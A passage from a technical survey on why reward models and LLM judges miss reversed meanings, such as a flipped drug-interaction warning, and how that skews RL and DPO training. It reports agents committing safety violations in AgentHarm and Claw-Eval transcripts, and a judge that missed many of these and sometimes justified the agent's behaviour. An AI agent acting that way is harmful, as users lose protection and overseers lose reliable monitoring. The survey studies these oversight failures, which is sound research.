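| Label flip | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that judges were robust on these two benchmarks and that changes in formatting affected them more than changes in meaning. The second conclusion fits HarmBench, where the judges scored lower on all three formatting tests than on the label flip. On FORTRESS, they scored lower on the label flip than on the formatting tests, and graded flipped responses no better than chance.

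The first conclusion is based on the judges averaging 37% to 53% on the essays and 60% to 79% on the safety benchmarks. But guessing would score about 17% on the essays' six-point scale and 50% on the benchmarks' yes-or-no questions. Relative to guessing, the judges did at least as well on the essays.

These figures are imprecise because there are so few items. On FORTRESS, which had ten items, the judges' label-flip scores ranged from 30% to 70%. The 95% confidence interval (computed here with Wilson's method) is 11% to 60% for the lowest score and 40% to 89% for the highest, so the judges may not really differ. HarmBench supposedly also had ten items, but its scores of 53.3% to 80% are multiples of one fifteenth. If it had fifteen items, the intervals are 30% to 75% for the lowest score and 55% to 93% for the highest.

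Some of the flips may also have failed. GPT-4o mini wrote them and Gemini 3 Pro checked them, but when Gemini's safety filters interfered, GPT-4o mini did the checking too. Human reviewers accepted all of them without changes. Contrast consistency would be more informative than accuracy on flipped responses alone, which doesn't show whether the verdict changed.

### Violations in agent transcripts

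An agent acts through tools, so a small edit can reverse what it does while its messages to the user stay the same. For example, changing one setting in a file-cleaning command might make it delete files instead of only listing them. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses the term "argument blindness" for a judge's failure to notice a wrong value passed to a tool.

For AgentHarm, Dev and colleagues edited transcripts either to break the grading rules or to satisfy them. One language model planned the changes, which could span several messages, and another rewrote the chosen agent messages. Human reviewers had to change at least one message in 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, mostly because GPT-4o's safety training limited what it would write. They changed only 2 of the 16 corrected transcripts.

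| Judge | Planted violations caught | 95% interval | Corrected transcripts accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 64–97% | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 72–99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 64–97% | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 72–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 64–97% | 12 of 16 (75%) | 51–90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 (68.75%) | 44–86% | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 72–99% |

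Claude Opus 4.5 missed more violations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised more false alarms. Each difference amounts to three transcripts. All the judges graded the same sixteen transcripts, and a paired test of either difference gives a p-value of at least 0.25, so chance could easily explain them. The best combination of three judges was exactly as accurate as the best single judge.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) compared two graders on safety violations that agents committed on their own. The main grader used fixed rules to check the values in each tool call and a language model for open-ended criteria. The other was a single judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which saw the full conversation, every tool call and the main grader's source code. Across more than 2,000 transcripts from five models, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the main grader found (44%, with an interval of 28% to 63%).

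That miss rate is higher than the 12.5% to 31% for planted violations. The judges and tasks differ and the intervals overlap, but the difference is in the same direction as in RewardBench 2, where reward models did worse on natural errors than on requested ones.

In *Claw-Eval*, the judge still missed the same 12 violations when it also received the server logs, and it added two false alarms, so missing information doesn't explain the failures. The judge was given the rules but did not apply them reliably, and it sometimes justified the agent's behavior. A program that reads the value directly is a safer check for a setting such as "list" or "delete".

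## What missed reversals do to training by reinforcement learning

If a scorer gives nearly equal grades to a warning and its reversal, reinforcement learning does little to favor the warning. How much this matters depends on how often the model already writes each version and on how the training method turns scores into updates.

### From the margin to the trained model

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best model under the RLHF objective, whose KL penalty has strength β, gives each answer y the probability

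π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short proof. For a given prompt, set the derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) to zero, using a multiplier λ to keep the total probability at 1:

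r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives the formula, with λ and the other constants absorbed into Z.

Dividing the formula for an original answer by the formula for its reversal cancels Z. Taking logarithms then gives

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + margin/β.

Suppose the starting model writes the ibuprofen warning nine times as often as its reversal, and β is 0.1.

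| Margin | Odds of warning to reversal after training | Reversals as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.5 to 1 | 3.9% |
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 10.0% |
| −0.1 | 3.3 to 1 | 23.2% |

A margin of 0.1 corresponds to only a 52% to 48% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula, but here it removes more than half of the reversals.

A lower β makes small margins matter even more. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and they give 0.001 as an example of a low β. In RM-Bench's example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct answer led by 0.01. With β at 0.1, that margin would move odds of 9 to 1 in the correct answer's favor only to 9.9 to 1. With β at 0.001, it would move them to about 198,000 to 1, and a margin of −0.01 would leave the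 wrong answer ahead by about 2,400 to 1. We can therefore tell little about training from the size of a margin unless we also know β, and as β shrinks, the margin's sign matters more than its size. With no penalty, as Korbak and colleagues note, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer.

When two versions get equal scores, training keeps the ratio between them the same, but it can still make the dangerous one more common. Suppose the starting model gives the warning 9% of the time, the reversal 1%, and a vague answer 90%. The scorer rates both the warning and the reversal 0.2 points above the vague answer because they are clear and specific. With β at 0.1, the warning rises to 41% and the reversal to 4.5%, so patients would see the dangerous advice more than four times as often as before.

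The formula describes the model that maximizes the objective, and real training usually stops well before reaching that model. The formula also treats each answer separately, but a language model that learns to warn about ibuprofen may become more careful about other drugs too.

### When the method rescales the scores

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is

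A = (r − m) / s,

where m is the average score in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Because of the division by s, the size of the advantages no longer depends on the scale of the scores.

In a hypothetical example, two scorers grade eight sampled answers about ibuprofen and warfarin. Seven answers give the warning and one reverses it. Both scorers take off 0.24 points for the reversal, as the medical judge in the earlier example did. One scorer ignores wording, while the other's scores also vary with wording, by a spread of roughly 0.7 points.

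| Answer | Score, wording ignored | Advantage | Score, wording counts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning 1 | 8.00 | +0.35 | 8.90 | +1.26 |
| Warning 2 | 8.00 | +0.35 | 7.30 | −0.91 |
| Warning 3 | 8.00 | +0.35 | 8.40 | +0.58 |
| Warning 4 | 8.00 | +0.35 | 6.90 | −1.45 |
| Warning 5 | 8.00 | +0.35 | 8.60 | +0.86 |
| Warning 6 | 8.00 | +0.35 | 7.70 | −0.37 |
| Warning 7 | 8.00 | +0.35 | 7.40 | −0.78 |
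| Reversal | 7.76 | −2.47 | 8.56 | +0.80 |

The first scorer's small margin is enough for training to penalise the reversal strongly, because a margin of 0.001 would produce the same advantages as a margin of 5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves the opposite case, in which a single answer that scores slightly above an otherwise tied group gets the same advantage as one correct answer among failures. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two answers per prompt, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores.

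With the second scorer, training reinforces the dangerous answer because of its pleasant wording and discourages four of the seven sound ones. If wording adds normally distributed noise with a spread of 0.70, a single reversed answer in a group of eight scores above the group's average about 37% of the time. The important quantity is therefore the margin relative to the noise, which the standardised margin measures.

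Random noise averages out over many groups. In this example, the average push against the reversal would reach twice its standard error after about 40 groups with one reversal each. A consistent preference for some style does not average out, so the model learns that style.

If the margin is exactly zero and the scorer ignores wording, all eight scores are equal, so the standard deviation is zero and the group provides no useful signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyzes this case for groups in which every answer is correct. If the margin is zero and wording does affect the scores, the advantages are as large as usual but unrelated to the advice.

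*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested ordinary GRPO without the division by s. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose scores are often close together and noisy, the change raised the win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answers, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. It had little effect in maths, where a program marked each answer right or wrong without noise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the division when training on a mixture of rubric scores, an overall grade and automatic checks.

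Leaving out the division by the standard deviation reduces the influence of prompts on which all the scores are close. This helps if the small differences are mostly noise, but it weakens a correct signal if the scorer has a tiny but reliable margin on reversals. It does not help a scorer distinguish a reversal from a difference in wording, because the order of scores within each group stays the same.

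### Contrast Instructions

The most direct attempt to connect this kind of insensitivity with a trained model's behavior is an early paper, *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (2023). Shen, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called Contrast Instructions from pairs of similar instructions that need different answers. For example, one instruction asks for the three primary colors in subtractive color models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and its partner asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). As in XSTest, the small change is in the request, and the answers can differ in many words.

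The pairs came from four datasets, covering questions from Stack Exchange, translation, summaries and paraphrases of tweets. A program selected instructions whose sentence vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, so that they would be close but not equivalent. Call the instructions A and B, and their answers a and b. There are two measures:

- Response consistency is the share of pairs in which r(A, a) > r(A, b), meaning that the right answer to an instruction outscores the answer to its partner.
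- Instruction consistency is the share in which r(A, a) > r(B, a), meaning that an answer scores higher with its own instruction than with the partner's.

Shen and colleagues trained their reward models from LLaMA 7B, a language model from early 2023. They estimated human performance by taking a majority vote among themselves on 100 items.

| Scorer | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Accuracy on ordinary test pairs |
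|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Standard reward model | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| With both general repairs | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
| Trained on contrast pairs | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% | – |

The standard reward model was right on three quarters of ordinary pairs and hardly better than chance on the contrast pairs. The response consistency result is more worrying, but the Bradley-Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts need not be comparable, and reinforcement learning doesn't usually need them to be. Some pairs were also very close in meaning. For example, two of the German sentences for translation both report that an earthquake in Indonesia killed 410 people.

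The first general repair, ConvexDA, works during training. It makes five versions of each training example by replacing words with synonyms, turns them into vectors, and reduces these to two dimensions. It then replaces the original example with a version at a corner of the cloud of points, so the amount of training data stays the same. The second, RewardFusion, works during scoring. It finds training examples whose vectors have a similarity of at least 0.95 to the answer being scored, and averages their scores with the answer's own.

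The two repairs together added only about four or five points. RewardFusion could also backfire on one-word reversals. A warning and its reversal often have very similar vectors, so if the warning is in the training data, its high score would raise the reversal's score.

Shen and colleagues then trained two language models on Stack Exchange questions, one with the standard reward model and one with a more consistent reward model. GPT-4 graded the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and people rated their answers to a random sample of questions.

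| Measure | Standard reward model | More consistent reward model |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, one turn (1 to 10) | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns (1 to 10) | 2.39 | 3.18 |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |

The gain in usefulness was statistically significant, but the small change in factuality was not meaningful. Reversed statements should affect factuality most, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that a more sensitive scorer leads to fewer reversed statements. It also compares only two trained models, whose reward models differed in more than consistency. According to the main text, the more consistent reward model learned from additional contrast pairs, which might have helped in other ways. An appendix instead describes it as the ConvexDA version, whose gain in consistency was much smaller.

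### Why accuracy predicts training results poorly

A scorer that ranks every original above its reversal can still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, the variance of the scores of answers that the language model is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled answers. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

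(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If a model gives only two answers, a warning with probability p and its reversal with probability 1 − p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p) × margin², where the margin is the difference between the two answers' rewards. A margin ten times smaller makes the variance 100 times smaller and the minimum training time about 4.6 times longer. This is a lower bound, so the real slowdown may be greater.

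Razin and colleagues also proved that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and fast with an almost entirely inaccurate one if it gives one good answer a much higher score than the others. To test the theory, they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality. A reward model that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did, but with smaller gaps between scores, improved the language model significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models with larger gaps.

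After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative correlation partly reflects the artificial scorer, which had perfect accuracy but small gaps between scores. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, when quality under inaccurate scorers levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The training method did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Doing so would have restored much of the artificial scorer's lost separation.

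Reward variance is also a limited measure, because it doesn't separate differences in content from differences in wording. In the invented medical example, with nine warnings for every reversal, the margin of 0.24 contributes about 0.005 to the variance and wording contributes 0.49. The total variance is large, but about 99% of it has nothing to do with the advice. If the scorer consistently favors certain wording, training will raise the reward quickly and change the style of the answers much more than their safety.

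Accuracy is enough for one common use of reward models, best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The scores aren't used for training, so the size of the gaps between them doesn't matter. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this use.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

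Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and show that some scoring errors do no harm to training or even speed it up. They analyse a simplified model with one prompt and exact updates. An answer gains probability at a rate that depends on its current probability times its advantage, meaning its score minus the model's current average. This produces five cases:

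| What the scorer gets wrong | Condition | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a bad answer above the best one | – | Harmful: the model may learn the bad answer |
| Gives a bad answer a middling score | The model writes it more often than the best answer, and it scores above the model's starting average | Harmful: training may stall at the bad answer |
| Gives an answer the wrong score | The score is still below the starting average | Usually benign |
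| Gives an answer the wrong score | The model almost never writes it | Benign |
| Scores a mediocre answer too low | The model writes it more often than the best answer | Beneficial: training reaches the best answer sooner |

The last case occurs because a mediocre answer that the model already writes often can gain nearly all the probability before the best answer becomes more likely. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and all others had −1. Lowering the mediocre answer's reward to −1 made the model converge directly on the best answer.

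A missed reversal gives a bad answer too high a score, so it doesn't fit the beneficial case. Whether it is harmful or benign depends on the language model being trained. If the model almost never recommends ibuprofen with warfarin, scoring that advice too highly has little effect. But to guarantee this over longer training, the model's initial probability of giving that advice has to be exponentially smaller. The error is also usually harmless if the reversal scores below the model's average answer. However, a reversal of a good answer keeps its clear, detailed style, so it will often score above average.

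A missed reversal does the most harm when it matches a misconception the model already has. If the warning and the reversal get the same above-average score, their advantages are equal, so the answer the model writes more often gains faster. With starting odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the warning, the warning becomes even more common. But if the model starts out recommending the combination nine times out of ten, the same tie makes the bad advice even more common. Only a KL penalty eventually pulls the odds back toward their starting value. Scorers may be especially likely to miss these reversals, since results on natural errors in RewardBench 2 suggest that reward models often share a language model's misconceptions.

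Similar wording also makes a model slower to learn to favor an answer over its reversal. In Shang and colleagues' analysis, raising the score of one answer also raises the probability of others with similar internal features. If the features of a warning and its reversal have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.95, and other answers affect both equally, the log-odds between them change one twentieth as fast as they would if the features were unrelated. The same overlap makes it hard to train a model with DPO on nearly identical pairs.

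The theory also suggests a better way to count errors, called harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected answer scores below the average of the language model's own answers. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and found that this measure usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A test of reversals could likewise count a miss as serious only if the reversed answer scores above that average. The average differs between language models, so a benchmark can't supply it.

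Partial credit can lead a model to learn only the easier part of a task. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. A rubric creates a similar situation when it gives a reversed ibuprofen answer points for naming the drugs and discussing bleeding. Rewarding only fully correct answers works only if the model sometimes produces one, because otherwise every answer gets zero.

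### Measured and inferred links

The argument that missed reversals make trained models less reliable has several links, and the evidence for them differs in kind.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Scorers often give corrupted answers scores close to the originals' | Measured, though mostly with edits larger than one word |
| The margin divided by β shifts the odds | Proved for the best possible model, not measured on reversals |
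| Normalisation enlarges small score differences, including noise | Follows from the formula; experiments measured its effect on general quality |
| Low reward variance slows training | Proved, and measured on small language models |
| A more consistent reward model trains a more useful language model | Measured in one comparison, without a clear gain in factuality |
| A scorer that misses reversals trains a model that writes more of them | Inferred |

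The experiments by Razin and Shang and their colleagues can't fill in the last row, because they mainly measured true quality with a reward model. If that reward model misses reversals too, a language model could start giving reversed advice without its measured quality dropping.

A direct test would train two copies of a language model on prompts where it sometimes gives reversed advice. One copy would train with a normal scorer, and the other with a scorer that gives each reversal the same score as its original. People or a program with the correct answers would count the reversals before and after training. With a KL penalty and long enough training, the formula predicts that the normal scorer will shift the odds between original and reversal by a factor of exp(margin/β), while the other scorer will leave them about the same.

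## Training scorers and language models on near-identical pairs

If a scorer misses reversals, the obvious fix is to train it on pairs of answers that differ only in a reversal. Similar extra training made a reward model more consistent on the Contrast Instructions benchmark.

Training a language model on such pairs with DPO is riskier than training a reward model on them, because both answers can become less likely. The model's probabilities must add up to 1, so some other answer then becomes more likely. Reward model scores have no such constraint, so it does no harm if the scores of both answers fall together.

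### CROME: better, worse and tied

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe CROME, a method that adds artificial pairs to a reward model's training data in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that should decide the quality of an answer, such as factuality or relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The label says which version is better.
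3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and CROME keeps those it gets wrong or is unsure about.

Ordered pairs go through the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For a tie, where Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when Δ is zero.

In the ibuprofen example, step 2 could turn the warning into its coherent reversal and label the reversal as worse. Step 3 could attach both versions to a question about Renaissance painting and label them a tie, since neither helps answer it. A scorer that gives a bonus for the word "not" would still score them differently, and training on the tie would teach it to stop giving that bonus. The ties also push the scorer to take the question into account.

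The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models that are based on Gemma 2 9B and compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Training | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| CROME | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

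CROME's gains over RRM are mostly in safety and reasoning. With standard reward models, which score one answer at a time, its average lead shrank to 2.0 points, and it did 3.3 points worse than RRM on Chat Hard. On reWordBench, CROME's pairwise version beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 harmless transformations.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried three kinds of tie, and models trained with any of them were more robust than a model trained only on better and worse versions. Ties with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while ties made by rewriting the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one worked best on reWordBench. The third kind used simple paraphrases, but the researchers warn that a paraphrase may accidentally change the content.

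### DynaCF: less weight for fragile preferences

*DynaCF* adds no new labels. It measures how far neutral rewrites move the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, and uses the result to decide how much each training pair counts. The sensitivity of a pair is

s = average change in the lead + μ × share of rewrites that flip the preference,

where μ sets the penalty for flips. The pair's Bradley-Terry loss then gets the weight

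w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

A pair whose preference depends on formatting therefore gets less weight, but at least a tenth of a normal pair's. The formula uses raw score changes, so a pair whose lead falls from 5 to 4 gets the minimum weight even though the preferred answer is still well ahead.

The accuracy of a reward model based on Qwen3-4B rose from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard split of RM-Bench and from 74.4% to 78.2% on the normal split. The larger Qwen3-8B gained 4.6 and 1.4 points. The weights have to be updated as the model learns. Computing them only once, before training, gave the 4B model an overall accuracy of 66.4%, compared with 69.0% without weighting and 73.1% with continual updates.

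DynaCF could work against training on reversals. In the invented medical example, the warning scores 0.24 points higher than its reversal, and harmless rewording typically moves scores by 0.70. Rewording the warning would then change the gap by 0.56 on average and flip the preference about 37% of the time. The pair's weight would be at most 0.44, and the penalty for flips would lower it further. Early in training, DynaCF might therefore give too little weight to the pairs that teach the scorer to detect reversals, whereas CROME's filter would tend to keep them because the scorer has low confidence on them.

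### RightDiff: listing the differences first

In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a judge that writes out its reasoning. Given two answers, it lists their differences and marks each one as material or immaterial. It turns the material differences into a rubric, checks both answers against each criterion, and picks the better answer.

A much larger model wrote the demonstrations. When writing the rubric, it saw the list of differences but not the answers, so it couldn't invent criteria to justify a favorite. The judge learned from 50,000 of these demonstrations and then from reinforcement learning on 5,000 comparisons that it found difficult. Its reward was

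(1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (share of the reference differences it found).

Each difference the judge names can match only one reference item, and any differences beyond the number of reference items don't count. Otherwise the judge could score well by naming one vague difference or listing very many.

| Training of the Qwen3-8B judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct verdict without the right reasons |
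|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Then reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Then verdict and reasons, added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% |
| Then verdict and reasons, multiplied | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the verdict nearly doubled the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons. It also lowered accuracy on RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to which answer is better. This is good evidence that a scorer can learn to pick the better answer without learning why it is better. However, a language model wrote the reference reasons, so the scorer's reasons were judged only by whether they agreed with that model's.

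Chen and colleagues say their judge outperforms all open-source reward models, but they don't compare it with Skywork-Reward-V2, whose version based on Qwen3-8B averages 82.6 on RM-Bench.

The approach suits minimal pairs because a list of differences between the ibuprofen warning and its reversal contains little besides the reversal. It doesn't work when a judge grades one answer at a time, since there is no second answer to compare. Finding the difference also doesn't show which version is true.

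The main results for all three methods come from general benchmarks, none of which isolates reversed meanings. The closest is the chat domain of RM-Bench, which includes injected factual errors. There, DynaCF raised the 4B model's score from 65.5% to 71.2%, and the larger RightDiff judge scored 73.1%, compared with 67.2% for GPT-4o. These higher scores could come from being less swayed by style rather than from reading small edits more closely.

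### Steady under paraphrase, alert to reversals

Paraphrase training, as used with reWordBench, can shrink a scorer's margin on reversals too. A simple model shows how. Suppose both kinds of edit change the same internal feature, a paraphrase half as much as a reversal, and the scorer learns only how much weight to give that feature. Using CROME's two losses, the best margin between an original and its reversal depends on the mix of training pairs:

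| Training data | Best margin on a reversal |
|---|---|
| One tied paraphrase per reversal | 2.0 |
| Ten tied paraphrases per reversal | 0.6 |
| Tied paraphrases only | 0 |

The effect of paraphrase shrinks in the same proportion as the raw margin, so the standardised margin doesn't improve. Improving it requires a second feature that responds to reversals but not to paraphrases. Unlike ties alone, reversing pairs push training toward such a feature.

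CROME's ablation suggests that the two aims are compatible, since adding ties to ordered pairs improved both robustness and accuracy on RewardBench. But nobody seems to have measured how paraphrase training alone affects the margin on reversals. Training data should also include varied reversing edits, since training an embedding model on the negation data behind NegBLEURT made it less sensitive to replaced names.

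### Why DPO can lower both answers

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between its two terms, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. If the log-probability of the ibuprofen warning falls by 1 during training and that of its reversal falls by 3, the gap grows by 2, and the loss is as low as if the warning had risen by 2 and the reversal had not changed. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore warns that accuracy at predicting preferences does not show that a model's own answers have improved.

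The loss permits this outcome, and similar answers make it likely. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which to change the model's weights to raise each one. A small DPO step moves the weights along g₊ − g₋. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the preferred answer then changes in proportion to

‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋,

while the gap changes in proportion to ‖g₊ − g₋‖², which is never negative. So the gap grows, but the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever g₊·g₋ is larger than ‖g₊‖². For two answers that share nearly all their words, the gradients point in almost the same direction, and a slightly longer g₋ is enough.

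Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and produced it in a very simple setting. A model was given a statement and output one token (a word or piece of a word) to indicate whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred token in the ordinary way, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

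| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

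Training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". The explanation lies in the vectors that a language model uses to turn its internal state into a score for each token. Invented vectors with two numbers show how it works. The first number measures how negative a word is, and the second how well it fits as a reply to a yes-or-no question:

No = (1, 1), Never = (1.5, 0), Yes = (−1, 1).

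DPO moves the internal state along No − Never = (−0.5, 1). The dot product of this direction with each token's vector gives the change in that token's score: +0.5 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and +1.5 for "Yes". Although "No" and "Never" are both negative, subtracting one from the other gives a direction that points away from negative words. If the starting probabilities are 85% for "No", 5% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", the average change is about +0.54. "No" gains less than this, so it becomes slightly less likely, while "Yes" becomes more likely.

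The table also gives some reason for optimism about training on reversals, because the harmful shifts came from pairs with similar meanings. When the two tokens were opposites, such as "Yes" and "No", the preferred token still lost probability, but most of the notable gains went to its synonyms. It is an open question whether this holds for whole answers that differ by one "not", because the words they share add another source of overlap.

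### Measuring the risk with CHES

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Add up the model's internal states at every position in the preferred answer to get H₊, and do the same for the rejected answer to get H₋. Then

CHES = H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖².

This has the same form as the gradient condition with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall. If H₊ and H₋ are equally long vectors, the score can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero only when they are identical. A warning and its one-word reversal should therefore score near the top among answers of equal length. The raw score also tends to rise when the rejected answer is longer than the preferred one, so the researchers used a length-normalised version for filtering.

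In a test of CHES on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. The ranking of the groups by CHES score perfectly matched their ranking by severity of displacement. In the groups with low scores, the preferred answers became more likely.

This result conflicts with Pal and colleagues' (2024) suggestion that displacement comes from pairs with a low edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one answer into the other. When Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback by normalised edit distance instead, preferred answers became more likely in almost every group, and the few falls were minor. Edit distance also does not seem to explain the one-token experiments, where the probability went to synonyms in some cases and to opposites in others, even though each pair differed by exactly one token.

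So edit distance is a poor way to find the harmful pairs in ordinary preference data. But UltraFeedback consists mostly of separately written answers, and a dataset in which every pair differs by a single "not" could still be harmful. Both measures would flag such pairs, so their disagreement matters less there than in ordinary data.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge labelled the answers, and refusals counted as better. If both answers got the same label, a reward model chose between them. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals.

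| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drop on new prompts was similar. The training had no goal except refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result. Training the model to prefer one refusal to another had the same effect as training it to prefer "No" to "Never", moving probability from both refusals to compliance. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of compliant answers.

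This failure can occur even if the scorer catches reversals, since every label that preferred a refusal to compliance could be correct. But weak scorers may add to it. Someone who picks DPO pairs only by a weak scorer's scores would end up with many near-ties between answers that mean the same thing.

### Filtering, and the case for keeping similar pairs

As a remedy, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling, and they rose more than when the researchers kept all the pairs and added an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

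Filtering would probably discard reversals first. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and training on them differently. Its method, MixDPO, uses DPO when the two answers' ratings are far apart and ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer when they are close. The fine-tuning directly raises the preferred answer's probability. MixDPO improved general quality over DPO on three benchmarks with AI judges.

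However, MixDPO defines difficulty by the gap in ratings, not by similar wording. It would use the ibuprofen pair for DPO if the rater recognised the dangerous advice and scored the two answers far apart. If the rater missed the reversal, MixDPO would use the pair for fine-tuning instead, possibly with the dangerous version as the preferred answer.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the DPO loss on similar pairs with a method that tries small random changes to the model's weights. The method checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, then combines the results into an update. DPO's loss does not require both of these outcomes.

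### Changing the loss

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a number f between 0 and 1. This weakens the push against the rejected answer. Suppose g₊ has length 1, g₋ has length 1.1, and their cosine similarity is 0.95. In units of the step size, the log-probabilities then change as follows:

| f | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
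|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | −0.045 | −0.165 | 0.120 |
| 0.9 | +0.060 | −0.044 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | +0.164 | +0.077 | 0.087 |

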